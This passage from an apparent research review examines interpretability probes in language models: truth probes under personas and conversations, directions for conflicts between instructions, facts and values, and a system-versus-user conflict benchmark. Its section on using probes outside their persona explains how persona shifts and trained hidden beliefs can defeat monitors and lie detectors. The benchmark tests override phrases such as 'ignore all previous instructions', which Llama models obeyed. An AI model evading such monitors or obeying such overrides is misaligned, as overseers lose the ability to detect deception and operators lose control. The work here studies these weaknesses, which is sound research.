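A system prompt alone made the model answer every identity question in character, but the truth scores changed little. For all 15 characters, both prompting and ordinary fine-tuning raised the scores of false claims the character believed relative to matched falsehoods. After fine-tuning, these claims still averaged only 0.43, compared with 0.86 for true claims that the character would have accepted. Fine-tuning had added just 0.05, so the false beliefs must have started at about 0.38. The probe may therefore respond partly to how plausible a claim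 sounds.

In one example from Sturgeon and colleagues, a fine-tuned Darwin character asserts that the aether exists. When challenged, he admits that he is no physicist and should not have spoken with such certainty. Modest deference to experts probably doesn't explain this on its own, because it would apply to true claims too. The fine-tuned characters stood by 64.9% of the true claims and only 14.2% of the false ones.

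Models trained with Open Character Training denied modern truths 37.5 percentage points more often than the original model. The directions of retrained truth probes had an average cosine similarity of 0.40 with the original after this training, compared with about 0.58 after misalignment training and 0.82 or more after ordinary fine-tuning. Heavier training therefore seems to change how the model encodes truth as well as which claims it marks as true.

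### Factuality during a conversation

Larger changes can occur without any training. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, gave Gemma-3-27B yes-or-no questions together with each possible answer. They trained a probe to recognise factual answers from the activation at the "Yes" or "No" token. For a set of questions, they computed

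margin = Σ_q [φ(q, a⁺) − φ(q, a⁻)]

where φ is the probe's score, a⁺ the factual answer to question q and a⁻ the false one. A negative margin means that the false answers look more factual to the probe than the true ones.

The researchers first told the model that it was "opposite day" and showed it a few reversed answers. The margin became negative, which suggests that the probe had partly learned which answer fit the context. They therefore retrained the probe on both ordinary and opposite-day prompts, labeled according to the real facts.

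They used the new probe while replaying two conversations that other models had written. In one, a model discusses its own consciousness. In the other, a model praises the power of chakras and eventually describes itself as a god. The margin for general science questions stayed positive throughout both, but the margin for questions about the conversation's topic became negative. The model's answers changed in the same way. Its accuracy on chakra questions fell from 77.8% to 0%, while its accuracy on general questions fell only from 99% to 95%.

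The changes seem to depend on the role the model is playing. In a scripted argument between two models over whether they were conscious, the margin swung back and forth as Gemma took each side. After the chakra conversation, the margin partly recovered when the model criticised its earlier replies in a single exchange. A science-fiction story about a civilisation inside the Sun, written at a user's request, hardly affected the margin. Lampinen and colleagues interpret this as role-play rather than a lasting change in what the model knows. The effect was somewhat weaker in the 12-billion-parameter Gemma and almost absent in the 4-billion-parameter one.

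### Whether answers depend on the truth direction

A shift in truth scores would be better evidence about a model's beliefs if the model used those scores to answer. Ghosh (2026), in *Truth probes follow the persona, but the answer doesn't go through them*, tested this by asking models to play a European scholar living in 1500. Models from the Qwen, Llama, Gemma and OLMo families normally said that 3 to 6% of the falsehoods people believed in 1500 were true, but this rose to 41 to 89% when they played the scholar. The truth probes' readings shifted to match.

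Ghosh then removed the truth directions from the activations, and the persona's effect on the answers shrank by only 0 to 13%. If a persona raised the share of falsehoods that a model calls true from 5% to 65%, for example, a 13% smaller effect would still raise it to about 57%. A truth probe at the answer position correlated with the answers at 0.82 to 0.94, but it accounted for only 1 to 18% of the effect.

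The scholar persona therefore seems to change both the probe's truth score and the model's answer, mostly through separate mechanisms. If the probe scores "the Sun orbits the Earth" as true, the model may be representing that the scholar would accept the claim. The score alone doesn't show that the model relies on the claim when it answers or reasons, so tests like those used on Darwin are needed too.

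Despite Ghosh's result, the models may still represent truth when they answer. The experiments used only linear probes, and the same information might remain in other directions or in a non-linear form. Ghosh is also less certain about the mechanism than about the persona's effect on answers.

Gilg and colleagues' steering result is compatible with this one, because they added a preference vector, whereas Ghosh removed truth directions.

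### Why the results differ

Sturgeon and colleagues found that role-play barely moved truth scores, while Lampinen and colleagues found reversals. Their experiments differed in several ways at once.

| Study | Property probed | Model | Token position | Effect of persona or conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sturgeon and colleagues | Truth of historical claims | Llama-3.3-70B, Qwen-3-8B | End of a claim in the user's message | Small rise without heavy training |
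| Lampinen and colleagues | Factuality of answers | Gemma-3-27B | "Yes" or "No" in the model's turn | Reversal on the conversation's topic |
| Gilg and colleagues | Preference for harmless tasks | Gemma-3-27B | End of the model's reply | Reversal |
| Gilg and colleagues | Preference for harmless tasks | Qwen-3.5-122B | End of the model's reply | Smaller gap, no reversal |

Token position might explain the difference, but two results count against it. A model reading a claim in a user's message has not yet had to respond to it as Darwin, whereas at the "Yes" token it is already speaking in character. Yet Sturgeon and colleagues also scored their claims in the model's own turn, and their results didn't change significantly. Gilg and colleagues' preference probe, which also separates true statements from false ones, reversed at the end of the user's message when Gemma played a compulsive liar,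 with the gap going from 1.9 standard deviations to −1.84. However, a liar who inverts every fact is closer to opposite day than to Darwin, and the text-embedding probe also reversed when the prompt told the model to lie.

The choice of model can't explain everything either, since Ghosh found shifts in all four families. The content of the claims may matter more, since whether a model is conscious is less settled than whether the aether exists, and Lampinen and colleagues saw little change on basic science. The conversations in Lampinen and colleagues' study also built up a role over several turns, while Sturgeon and colleagues mostly used a prompt or fine-tuning. To decide between these explanations, researchers would need to read the same claims at several positions in one model, after both a short prompt and a long conversation.

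### Using a probe or vector outside its persona

A monitor that treats low scores on the Assistant's preference probe as a warning of harmful activity could miss harmful replies from the evil persona in Gemma, because they score higher than harmless ones. A lie detector that compares a model's statements with its truth scores has a similar weakness, because it detects no conflict if the persona shifts both.

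Training can also defeat detectors that work on prompted lies. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, UK AI Security Institute, 2026) tested four detectors on 31 open-weight models, and all four worked better on prompted lying as the models became more capable. The researchers then tried the detectors on 13 models trained to hold hidden beliefs, which they had verified in the models' written reasoning. Every detector based on activations or output probabilities did much worse. A judge that read the written reasoning still reached a balanced accuracy of 0.82, partly because the researchers had selected models whose reasoning revealed their beliefs.

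A steering vector's effect can also depend on the persona or the conversation. Under the Assistant persona, adding Gilg and colleagues' preference vector throughout the prompt raised compliance with harmful requests from 0% to 65% but did not measurably make the persona evil. Under the evil persona, the same vector appeared to make the persona more evil in open-ended replies. Lampinen and colleagues found a direction that pushed Gemma towards answering "Yes" to questions about chakras in an empty conversation, but towards "No" after the chakra conversation. On questions about consciousness, the effect was similar before and after.

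Training a probe on several personas helps it generalize to new ones. Gilg and colleagues kept the total number of tasks at 2,000 and found that going from one training persona to four raised the average correlation on a new persona from 0.49 to 0.71. But the probe may still have the wrong sign or threshold for an unusual character. So a probe that predicts whether the default Assistant will follow the English rule or the French request needs a separate test on pirate prompts, with labels taken from the pirate's own replies.

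## Whether different kinds of conflict have different directions

Instruction conflicts differ in their source of authority, such as system against user or CEO against intern, and in their content, such as language or length. A model could have separate directions for different sources of authority, for different kinds of content, for both or for neither.

The answer also depends on what the probe has to tell apart.

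| Task | In the pirate case | What the probe compares |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting a conflict | Do the two messages contradict each other? | Prompts with a conflict and similar prompts without one |
| Naming its type | Is the conflict over language or length? Is it between system and user, or CEO and intern? | Conflicts of different types |
| Deciding it | Will the reply be in English? | Conflicts of the same type that end differently |

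Success at one task is little evidence of success at the others. For example, a probe could easily distinguish system-user prompts from CEO-intern prompts by their wording and role markers, even if the model resolved both conflicts in exactly the same way.

### One dispute under four kinds of authority

Zeng compared outcome directions in Llama-3.1-8B across four framings of a conflict between two instructions. One framing put one instruction in the system message and the other in the user message. The other three put both instructions in the user message and used the social framings from *Control Illusion* (CEO and intern, *Nature* and blog, majority and minority). The 120,000 prompts covered every kind of constraint from that study except capital letters, with 30 variations of each.

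Zeng labelled the model's reply to each prompt "primary" if it obeyed the higher-ranked instruction, "secondary" if it obeyed the other one, and "neither" otherwise. For each framing and layer, a logistic regression with one weight vector per label then predicted the label from the activation at the last token of the prompt.

The probes scored above 0.89 AUC in all four framings. Their scores rose steeply through the early layers, levelled off near layer 10 of 32 and fell slightly after the peak. The outcome was readable at earlier layers, and more clearly, in system-user conflicts than in social ones.

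Zeng then compared the weight vectors from different framings. At the feed-forward output of layer 12, the system-user vector for "primary" had a cosine near or slightly below zero with each of the three social vectors, while the social vectors were similar to each other. The vectors for "secondary" showed the same split, but it was much weaker for "neither", where the system-user vector had small positive cosines with the rest. The pattern was the same for attention outputs at layer 10 and the residual stream at layer 11. Zeng concludes that system-user and social conflicts form distinct, orthogonal subspaces.

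### From low cosines to distinct subspaces

That conclusion needs five premises:

1. The probes read something about the outcome that surface features of the prompt don't already give away.
2. A probe's weights point along the direction in which the outcome varies.
3. The near-zero cosines reflect different directions and not noisy estimates.
4. The framings differ only in the source of authority.
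5. One direction per framing stands for everything the model uses to settle that type of conflict.

Zeng claimed that the probes go beyond surface features but had no baseline to support this. The surface-feature baseline that Balp-Straffon and colleagues built for the same Llama model had a balanced accuracy of 80%. The AUC of 0.89 is also less impressive than it looks. Zeng used a micro-averaged AUC, which treats each prompt as three yes-or-no questions, one per outcome, and ranks all the answers together. If the model obeyed the system in 10% of prompts, the user in 80% and neither in 10%, a classifier that ignored the activations and predicted those three percentages for every prompt would score 0.85.

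The weights may not point along the direction in which the outcome varies, because they also cancel noise. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) notes this about linear classifiers in general. In the three-way probe, only differences between the weight vectors affect the predictions, and the vector for "primary" mixes the contrast with "secondary" and the contrast with "neither". The difference between the "primary" and "secondary" vectors would be a better measure of which side wins.

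The effect of noise is harder to assess. The social vectors resembled each other, so the method can find similar directions when they exist. But the system-user estimate may be noisier than the others. In *Control Illusion*, Llama-3.1-8B obeyed only the system message in about 10% of conflicts. At that rate, a quarter of Zeng's prompts would contain about 3,000 examples of a "primary" outcome, fewer than the 4,096 dimensions of the activations. The outcomes also differed greatly between framings. In Zeng's attribution analysis, the higher-ranked instruction contributed at least as much as the other instruction to the first token of the reply in 6.5% of system-user prompts and 71.0% of majority-minority prompts. Estimating the system-user direction twice, on separate halves of the prompts, would show how much of the low cosine comes from noise.

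The premise about authority is false because the prompt layout changed along with authority. Every social prompt had both instructions in one message, while every system-user prompt split them across two. Since the layout is constant within a framing, a probe can't use it as a direct cue to the outcome, but the layout can still change the direction the probe finds.

Probes trained on two kinds of conflict could have a cosine close to zero even if the model represented the choice in the same way for both. Suppose the model represents only whether it will obey the first instruction or the second. The system message always comes first in system-user prompts, so "primary wins" means the same as "first wins", and a probe trained on these prompts finds the first-versus-second direction. But if the CEO's line comes first in half the CEO-intern prompts, as it did in *Control Illusion*, "primary wins"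 means "first wins" in one half and "second wins" in the other. The same direction then doesn't help a linear probe predict whether the primary instruction wins, so the probe's weights will point elsewhere.

The model's bias toward certain content could have a similar effect. If it tends to give long answers whoever asks for them, one probe may detect a request for length in the system message, and the other may detect one beside the word "CEO". These are different features of the text, so they may well have different directions.

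As for the last premise, a single weight vector is only a small part of what a model uses to settle a conflict. Zeng didn't report whether the system-user probe could predict outcomes in the social prompts, which would have been a more direct test than the cosine. Zeng cites a steering vector that failed to strengthen obedience to the system, but that vector was the difference between average activations for majority-minority and system-user prompts, so it captures the type and layout of a conflict rather than its outcome.

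Some of the evidence does favour Zeng. Every framing used the same model, kinds of constraint and probing method, so a change of method can't explain the low cosines. The directions for the three social framings also grouped together, even though their wording is quite different. The model may treat social authority as a single kind of thing, but the grouping could also come from the framings' shared layout, and Zeng's data can't distinguish between the two explanations.

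### An experiment to separate authority from layout

Two more versions of the conflict would separate them.

| | Instructions in two messages | Instructions in one message |
|---|---|---|
| System against user | The English rule is in the system message and the French request in the user's | The user's message contains "System rule: English. User request: French." |
| CEO against intern | The CEO's line is in one user message and the intern's in the next | The user's message contains "The CEO wants English. The intern wants French." |

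Zeng tested the top-left and bottom-right cells, which differ in both authority and layout. A researcher who tested all four cells could compare their directions, which should match within each row if they depend on authority and within each column if they depend on layout.

The researcher would have to vary the order of the instructions wherever the template allows it and include equal numbers of each outcome in each cell. They should also test each probe on the other three cells, using AUROC. Even with these controls, a mismatch in the top row would be harder to interpret than a match, because the words "System rule" in a user's message may not carry the same authority as a real system message.

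Balp-Straffon and colleagues tested part of this comparison on behaviour. They measured how often eight models followed a constraint in the system message over a conflicting one in the user's message. They then put the same two constraints in one user message, without labels, and measured how often the models followed the first one. Gemma-4-31B followed the constraint 45 percentage points more often when it was in the system message than when both were in the user message. Llama-3.1-8B, which Zeng probed, followed it 29 points less often.

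The 29 points aren't due to the system role alone either, since moving a constraint to the system message also separates it from the competing constraint. Laddha and colleagues found that models follow the first of two conflicting instructions over the second much more often when both are in the same message. The result still shows that layout and role can greatly change the outcome in Zeng's model without any CEO or intern. Balp-Straffon and colleagues didn't compare the outcome directions in the two layouts.

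### Conflicts sorted by content

Balp-Straffon and colleagues probed only conflicts between system and user, which removes the problem of layout. Their 41 pairs of constraints cover language, formatting, word choice, tone, syntax and content requirements. To test transfer, they trained covariance-corrected probes on one category and used them to predict outcomes in another. This test also covered gpt-oss-20b. The scores are balanced accuracies, for which chance is 0.5.

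| Test data | Qwen2.5-7B | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|
| Same category, mean | 0.68 | 0.65 |
| Another category, mean | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| Another category, range | 0.39–0.60 | 0.42–0.67 |

On average, a probe trained on one category did no better than guessing when tested on another in Qwen, and only slightly better in gpt-oss. Balp-Straffon and colleagues describe the pattern as structured rather than random, because probes transferred between some pairs of categories and reversed on others.

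Even the scores within a category are far below the method's best scores on all the categories pooled, which were 0.95 and 0.93. One reason is that a pooled probe can succeed by recognising which constraints are in conflict, which helps less within a single category. The surface-feature baseline scored 0.75 on Qwen's pooled data and 0.77 on gpt-oss's.

The amount of data probably matters as well, because each category has only a fraction of the examples and inverting a covariance matrix amplifies noise when examples are scarce. The pooled scores are also the best found across layers and token positions. Qwen's best score came from the last token of its reply, after the model had followed one instruction or the other.

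The failed transfer therefore has at least two possible explanations. Qwen might settle language and formatting conflicts along different directions, or the probes might mostly detect content, such as which message asked for bullet points, and miss any general signal that the system message wins. The same probes also failed to transfer between token positions. They worked well at the position they were trained on, but scored 0.47 to 0.53 when trained at the end of the system message and tested elsewhere, or the reverse. Evidently, these probes often fail to transfer even when the kind of conflict stays the same.

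Transfer can also depend on the layer. In *That's Deprecated!*, Bae, Churchwell and colleagues (2025) studied conflicts between a model's memorised knowledge and its prompt. In one task, the prompt contradicted the model's knowledge of capital cities or Olympic champions. In another, it stated that a Python function the model had just used was deprecated. A probe at the first token of the answer learned to predict whether the model would rely on its memory or the prompt.

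When the researchers trained the probe on questions and tested it on code, accuracy stayed near 50% in most layers of three Llama models, but it rose as high as 80.65% in layers 18 to 21 of the 8B model. High accuracy in four adjacent layers is less likely to be a fluke than in a single layer. However, the models relied on memory for most of the coding tasks, so the peak would be weaker evidence if the test set had the same imbalance. If the peak is real, two kinds of conflict can share an outcome direction in one part of a model but not in the rest, and a test at a single layer could miss that shared direction.

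### Conflicts between facts

Researchers have studied conflicts between facts longer than conflicts between instructions, and they usually sort factual conflicts by where the facts come from. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) describes three classes. In the first, the prompt contradicts what the model has memorised. In the second, two passages in the prompt contradict each other. In the third, the model's memory is inconsistent, so it answers differently when a question is rephrased. The pirate case is closest to the second class, but factual conflicts often have a correct answer, whereas the choice between English and French depends on which instruction ranks higher.

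*Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) divides contradictions within a prompt into six types, with 5,781 examples. Temporal conflicts involve claims that were true at different times, and ambiguity conflicts involve two people or things with the same name. Inferential conflicts come from faulty reasoning, misinformation conflicts from false evidence, perspective conflicts from opposing opinions, and granularity conflicts from answers at different levels of detail.

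For each type of conflict, the researchers trained a probe at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B to distinguish conflicting prompts from consistent versions. The probes for most types reached an AUC above 0.85 in the middle to late layers. Temporal and ambiguity conflicts became detectable first, and inferential and misinformation conflicts later. Detection of perspective conflicts peaked in the middle layers and then declined. Granularity conflicts were easier to detect in the early and late layers than in between. The types became detectable in a similar order in a second model, gpt-oss-20b.

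The types also differed in how widely their activations spread. Yang and colleagues measured the share of variance in the ten strongest components, then subtracted the share for the consistent versions. Temporal conflicts concentrated the activations in fewer directions, while granularity and ambiguity conflicts spread them across more. Inferential and misinformation conflicts made little difference.

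These results show only that the probes can detect each type of conflict. Each probe distinguished one type from its own consistent version, so all six could have used the same direction. Testing each probe on the other types, such as the temporal probe on ambiguity conflicts, would show whether they did. The types also came from different datasets, and GPT-5 wrote some of the contradicting evidence, so some of the differences in timing and spread may come from the texts.

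Llama-3.1-8B also resolved some detectable conflicts poorly. Temporal conflicts were among the first that a probe could detect, but the model answered only 19.5% of them correctly, compared with 68.0% for GPT-5. In the summarising tasks, Llama relied too heavily on whichever piece of evidence came first. For ambiguity conflicts, which had about three pieces of evidence on average, the first piece accounted for 69.0% of the influence on the summary.

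A probe can also identify the type of a conflict. *Diagnosing Knowledge Conflict in Multimodal Long-Chain Reasoning* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied three models that reason in writing about images. The conflicts were between the image and the text, the image and the model's prior knowledge, or prior knowledge and the text. The paper distinguished an objective conflict, which exists in the input, from an effective conflict, which appears at a particular step of the model's reasoning. Between 78% and 90% of inputs with an objective conflict produced an effective one.

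At each token, a probe chose between "no conflict" and the three types. It missed 46.6% of the tokens where a conflict was active. When it detected a conflict, it identified the type correctly for 99.4% of conflicts between prior knowledge and text, 94.8% of those between image and text, and 80.7% of those between image and prior knowledge. Identifying the type was therefore much easier than detecting the conflict, at least at single tokens. Using the highest score within each conflicting passage, a linear probe reached an AUC of 93.2 to 98.8%, and a non-linear network did about equally well.

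But the probe may have partly detected which dataset an input came from. Each input contained only one type of conflict, and the inputs for the three types differed in other ways. For example, one model wrote an average of 1,769 tokens of reasoning for conflicts between image and text, but 239 for conflicts between prior knowledge and text. A useful control would be to test whether a probe could predict the type at tokens where no conflict was active. If it could, it would be detecting the kind of task instead of the kind of conflict.

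Two findings suggest that models have no single process for settling factual conflicts. *Where Knowledge Collides* (Pham, 2026) studied inconsistent facts within the memory of four models and found no evidence of one universal circuit. The conflicts often arose and ended in the final layers. *Memory vs. Context?* cites work by Li and colleagues on attention heads, the separate units within each attention layer. Some heads favour memory and others favour the prompt, but a slight change in the degree of conflict can reverse which one a head favours. A direction found in one set of factual conflicts may therefore fail on another set of the same type.

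### Conflicts between values

The ethics probes of Xu and colleagues extend the comparison to values. The partial transfer from deontology, which judges an act by duties and rules, to virtue amounted to 67% accuracy, compared with 51% from commonsense to justice. The researchers then examined whether disagreement between the probes for deontology and utilitarianism, which judges by outcomes, predicts indecision. They scored it as

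C = |p_d − p_u| × min(c_d, c_u)

where p_d and p_u are the probabilities from the two probes, and each confidence c is 2|p − 0.5|. If the probes give 0.95 and 0.10, they are both confident and the score is 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68. If the second gives 0.45 instead, it is barely confident and the score falls to 0.05.

They took scenarios from the top and bottom quarters of these scores, had the models answer each one ten times, and measured the entropy of the choices. The entropy is zero if all ten answers agree and highest if they split evenly. Entropy rose with the conflict score in all three models, with a correlation of 0.36 in Mistral-7B, 0.29 in Qwen-2.5-7B and 0.32 in Llama-3.3-70B.

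This is one of the few results that connect an internal conflict between two directions with unstable behaviour, but it is weak. The correlations explain 8 to 13% of the variance, and leaving out the middle half of the scenarios tends to inflate correlations. Xu and colleagues didn't control for difficulty, and a hard question could make both the probes and the model less reliable. The probes often changed their predictions when the researchers paraphrased a scenario. Steering along the probe directions changed whether the models preferred option A or B, but didn't make their ethical judgements more accurate.

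Later work by the same lead author makes separate directions for duty and outcomes look less likely. Xu and Sun (2026), in *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable*, built one vector for Kantian ethics, a form of deontology, and one for utilitarianism. Each was the average change in activations when an instruction to apply the framework replaced a neutral one. Any two vectors can be split into a shared part s and a specific part d:

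v_K = s + d and v_U = s − d

In three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, d, the part that the two vectors did not share, made up only 5 to 8% of each vector's squared length, so the cosine between them was about 0.84 to 0.90. The shared part resembled the effect of an instruction to apply an ethical framework without naming one.

The two vectors also had nearly the same effect on the models' answers. An instruction to reason as a Kantian raised an answer's Kantian score and lowered its utilitarian score, and the utilitarian instruction did the opposite, but each vector moved both scores in the same direction. At the lower of two strengths, between a fifth and more than half of the answers were word-for-word identical under both vectors, though in Qwen most of these were the same as the unsteered answer. Vectors for an optimistic and a pessimistic tone, built in the same way, were much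 less similar and made the answers diverge.

A high cosine can thus be as misleading as a low one. The Kantian and utilitarian vectors were similar because each came from a comparison with a neutral instruction that asked for no framework, so both included the effect of asking for one. Comparing the two instructions directly removes this shared part. Steering along the resulting difference, at strengths that kept the answers coherent, produced 25% to 40% as much separation as the instructions did. The models therefore have some direction that distinguishes the frameworks, but it is a small part of either vector.

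If values share components, conflicts between different pairs of values might also share a direction. *Steering Geometry* (2026) offers some support for this. With the steering methods that best matched the known structure of human values, pushing a model towards one value also helped compatible values and suppressed opposing ones.

Che and Wu (2026), in *Constitutional Value Potentials*, tested the idea directly on conflicts. They wrote requests that set two of ten values against each other. For example, a request for help removing a wasp nest sets helpfulness against harmlessness. The system message stated which value should take priority. They reversed that priority while keeping the request the same, so its topic couldn't reveal which value the model had been told to favour.

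They fitted a direction for each pair of values and found the single axis a that best summarised those directions. Each value i then received a number λ_i, its loading, chosen so that

w_ij ≈ (λ_i − λ_j)a

where w_ij is the direction for a conflict between values i and j. If the model treats every conflict separately, this should fail for a pair left out of the fitting. If the conflicts share an axis, the loadings from other pairs should show which end of it favours which value.

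Across five models, these predicted directions had an average AUROC of 0.69 to 0.81 on value pairs left out of the fitting. They did almost as well as directions trained on the pair itself when one of the values was helpfulness or autonomy, but worse when both values were protective, such as privacy and fairness. The shared axis may therefore mostly contrast doing what the user wants with protecting someone. Removing a refusal direction left most of the signal in the one model where this was tested, so the axis isn't simply refusal.

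These scores came from activations averaged over the whole reply, so they show that different conflicts produce similar activation patterns once the model has answered. At the last token of the prompt, the same kind of axis scored 0.79 to 0.88 on three pairs in the Qwen models, compared with 0.68 to 0.70 for a text classifier. For that test, though, the researchers used labels from each pair to set the sign and strength of that pair's direction.

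Steering experiments also suggested that the directions share a component. Che and Wu took the direction from one pair of values and applied it in Qwen2.5-7B to conflicts between a different pair. In 86% of 90 such combinations, the balance between the two conflicting values shifted as intended by more than 10 points on a scale from −100 to 100.

One of Che and Wu's pairs comes close to the pirate case because it sets compliance with an operator's standing rules against helpfulness to the user. They couldn't predict this pair's direction from the other conflicts because compliance appeared in no other pair, so they couldn't estimate compliance's loading. Adding another conflict that involves compliance, such as one between compliance and honesty, would make the test possible.

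## Reading which instruction will win before the model answers

At the last token of the pirate prompt, the model has processed the English rule and the French request but has not started its reply. Balp-Straffon and colleagues tested whether a probe can predict at this point which instruction the reply will follow. To get enough examples of both outcomes, they built a benchmark of system-user conflicts that a program can score.

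### Forty-one conflicts

Each of the 41 conflicts pairs two instructions that no reply can follow at the same time. The one closest to the pirate case sets English against Spanish. Others set JSON, a format for structured data, against plain English, bullet points against numbered lists, past tense against present, or an opening "Hello" against an opening "Greetings". A few include stranger instructions, such as writing without vowels.

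Every conflict has an automatic checker. Some checkers give a yes or no. For example, the checker for English and Spanish runs a language detector and counts replies labelled Catalan or Portuguese as Spanish. Others compute a score, such as the share of letters that are capitals, and compare it with a threshold. The researchers set a separate threshold for each model and conflict, looking for values that classified replies to single instructions correctly and that were far from the scores of most replies to conflicting instructions. After reading samples of the replies, they revised 19 of the 41 checkers. Some weaknesses remained. For example, the tense checker counts any reply without past-tense verbs as present tense, even if it is in the future tense.

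The benchmark has four conditions, shown here for one conflict.

| Condition | System message | User's message |
|---|---|---|
| A | Answer in English | The task |
| B | None | Answer in Spanish, and the task |
| C | Answer in English | Answer in Spanish, and the task |
| D | No instruction | Answer in English, answer in Spanish, and the task |

Conditions A and B check that the model can follow each instruction alone. C splits the two conflicting instructions between the system and user messages, and D puts both in one message. Every conflict also runs with the instructions swapped, so that Spanish is in the system message and English is in the user message. Without the swap, a model that tends to answer in English would appear to follow the system message.

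In condition C, the researchers also combined five wordings of the system message with five wordings of the user message. With 50 tasks, such as explaining photosynthesis, that makes 41 × 2 × 25 × 50 = 102,500 conflict prompts. The other conditions add 4,100 each, for a total of 114,800 prompts per model.

### Measuring the effect of the system message

The system compliance rate is the share of replies in condition C that obey the system's instruction rather than the user's, averaged over both placements. Suppose a model writes English in 30 of 50 replies when the system asks for English, and Spanish in 5 of 50 when the system asks for Spanish. Its rate is (0.60 + 0.10)/2 = 0.35. A reply that mixes the languages obeys neither instruction, so it lowers the rate.

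A model that ignored both messages and always wrote in English would score (1 + 0)/2 = 0.50, which looks like partial obedience. The second measure, the System Authority Delta (SAD), corrects for such preferences:

SAD = system compliance rate − D_first

D_first is the share of replies in condition D that obey the first instruction, and the compliance rate comes only from the plainly worded prompts. If the model in the example obeys the first instruction in half of its condition D replies, its SAD is 0.35 − 0.50 = −0.15. The model that always writes in English scores 0.50 in both conditions, so its SAD is zero.

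A negative SAD doesn't show that the system role hurts, because condition C also splits the instructions between two messages. In the models that Laddha and colleagues tested, the first line lost 20 to 61 percentage points when two lines were split between user messages. A model that gave the system role no weight could therefore have a negative SAD. A positive SAD is stronger evidence that the system role helps, since its effect probably had to outweigh the loss from splitting.

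### Three groups of models

Balp-Straffon and colleagues tested eight models, all of which followed a lone instruction at least 94% of the time, whether it came from the system or the user. When the instructions conflicted, the system compliance rate ranged from 0.10, for Llama-3.1-8B, to 0.96. The models can evidently follow the instructions, so the differences come from how they handle the conflict.

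| Model | Effect of the system message | SAD | Replies that mention the conflict (%) | Replies with a refusal (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | Helps | +0.45 | 4.1 | 3.0 |
| gpt-oss-20b | Helps | +0.20 | 0.3 | 4.2 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | Helps | +0.19 | 15.2 | 1.2 |
| Gemma-3-27B | None | +0.02 | 34.3 | 0.9 |
| Gemma-4-E2B | None | −0.03 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Hurts | −0.15 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
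| Llama-3.3-70B | Hurts | −0.26 | 6.3 | 4.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Hurts | −0.29 | 5.9 | 6.9 |

Gemma-3-27B is an accidental check on the measure. Its chat template puts the system text in the user's turn, so conditions C and D give it almost the same prompt, and its SAD should be close to zero. Its responses mentioned the conflict more often than any other model's, but this didn't lead them to favour the system instruction.

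In the Gemma-4 family, SAD rose with model size, from the small E2B to the 31-billion-parameter model. But the 70-billion-parameter Llama model did hardly better than the 8-billion-parameter one.

The result for gpt-oss-20b fits a more direct test. Laddha and colleagues gave gpt-oss models an operator's formatting rule either in a real developer message, the level operators use, or as the same labelled text in a user message. The models followed the rule 11 to 14 points more often when it was in the developer message. In tasks that involved tools or files, they followed it less often there than in the user message. The 41 conflicts mostly concern form and style, so these groups may not predict how a model treats a system rule about which tool to use.

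### A rule presented as part of the model's identity

One of the five system wordings ties the rule to the model's persona, telling the model that it is an assistant that always follows the rule and that the rule is "core to your identity". The others state the rule plainly, demand compliance whatever the user asks, describe the configuration as locked, or warn that the system will flag violations. The user's instruction is either plain or comes with a claim that the system instructions have changed, an appeal to helpfulness, a plea, or an order to ignore all previous instructions.

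The identity wording did not protect the rule in the Llama models. When the user told them to ignore all previous instructions, their system compliance rate was 0.02 or lower with every system wording. Gemma-4-31B's rate stayed high in all 25 combinations. Balp-Straffon and colleagues conclude that the Llamas are insensitive to how the system message frames its rule. Models that give the system message more weight can respond to the framing, as in gpt-oss-20b, where describing the configuration as locked raised compliance by 27 points over plain wording.

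This is a limited test of persona. The identity wording gives the model no character beyond following the rule. It also adds emphasis, so even a large effect could come from either the emphasis or the identity. A better test would compare "You are a pirate captain who speaks only English" with "You are a pirate captain. Answer only in English." Both prompts contain the same character and the same rule, but only the first makes the rule part of the character.

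### How accurately the probes predict the winner

For the probes, Balp-Straffon and colleagues kept only replies that obeyed exactly one side, then discarded some replies with the more common outcome so that both outcomes had equal numbers. They report balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on the two outcomes. The table gives the best score for each of the three kinds of probe and for a baseline that uses only which instructions conflict, how each message words them and which side each is on.

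| Classifier | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariance-corrected probe | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| Logistic regression probe | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.86 |
| Mean-difference probe | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.77 |
| Baseline without activations | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.77 |

In Llama, all three probes used the last token of the prompt. The covariance-corrected probe peaked at layer 26 of 32, the logistic regression probe at layer 20, and the mean-difference probe at layer 14. With shuffled labels, accuracy fell to chance.

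These scores are less impressive next to the baseline, which beat chance by 30 points in Llama, compared with 47 for the best probe. The mean-difference probe beat the baseline by only one point in Llama and not at all in the other two models, so the evidence that the activations contain extra information comes mainly from the other two methods.

Qwen's best score, 0.951, came from the last token of its reply, and gpt-oss's, 0.930, came from the first token it generated, so neither is a prediction made before the answer. These scores show that a probe can read the outcome in models from two different groups, but only Llama's peak shows how well a probe can predict it in advance.

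Similar signals appear when a prompt contains an attack. The abstract of *Do Large Language Models Encode Instruction Overwrites?* reports that linear probes could detect whether a model was carrying out its original task or an injected one, and that this held across models and attack templates.

### Accuracy before the model has seen the conflict

In Qwen and gpt-oss, the probes of Balp-Straffon and colleagues were accurate when trained and tested at the end of the system message, but they did not transfer between that position and other token positions.

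That accuracy is surprising, because attention only covers earlier tokens. The activations at the end of the system message are computed without the user's message, so the model can't have resolved a conflict with it by then. The probe there must be using information other than the outcome of that conflict.

The most likely explanation is that the probe detects the system's own instruction. On this benchmark, the user usually asks for the paired alternative, so a system instruction such as "Answer in English" makes the user's request largely predictable. If a model nearly always answers in English when one instruction asks for English and the other for Spanish, a probe that detects an English rule in the system message can predict that the system will win without any information about a decision.

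The probe at the end of the prompt could be doing the same thing. Its failure to transfer shows that it uses a different direction, but the model may encode the system's instruction differently at the two positions. The old threshold may also be wrong for the new position, which AUROC scores would reveal.

### A decision, a first word or a description of the prompt

The 17-point advantage over the baseline in Llama has at least three possible sources. The activations might encode a decision about which instruction to obey, the first word the model will write, or a more detailed description of the prompt than the baseline had.

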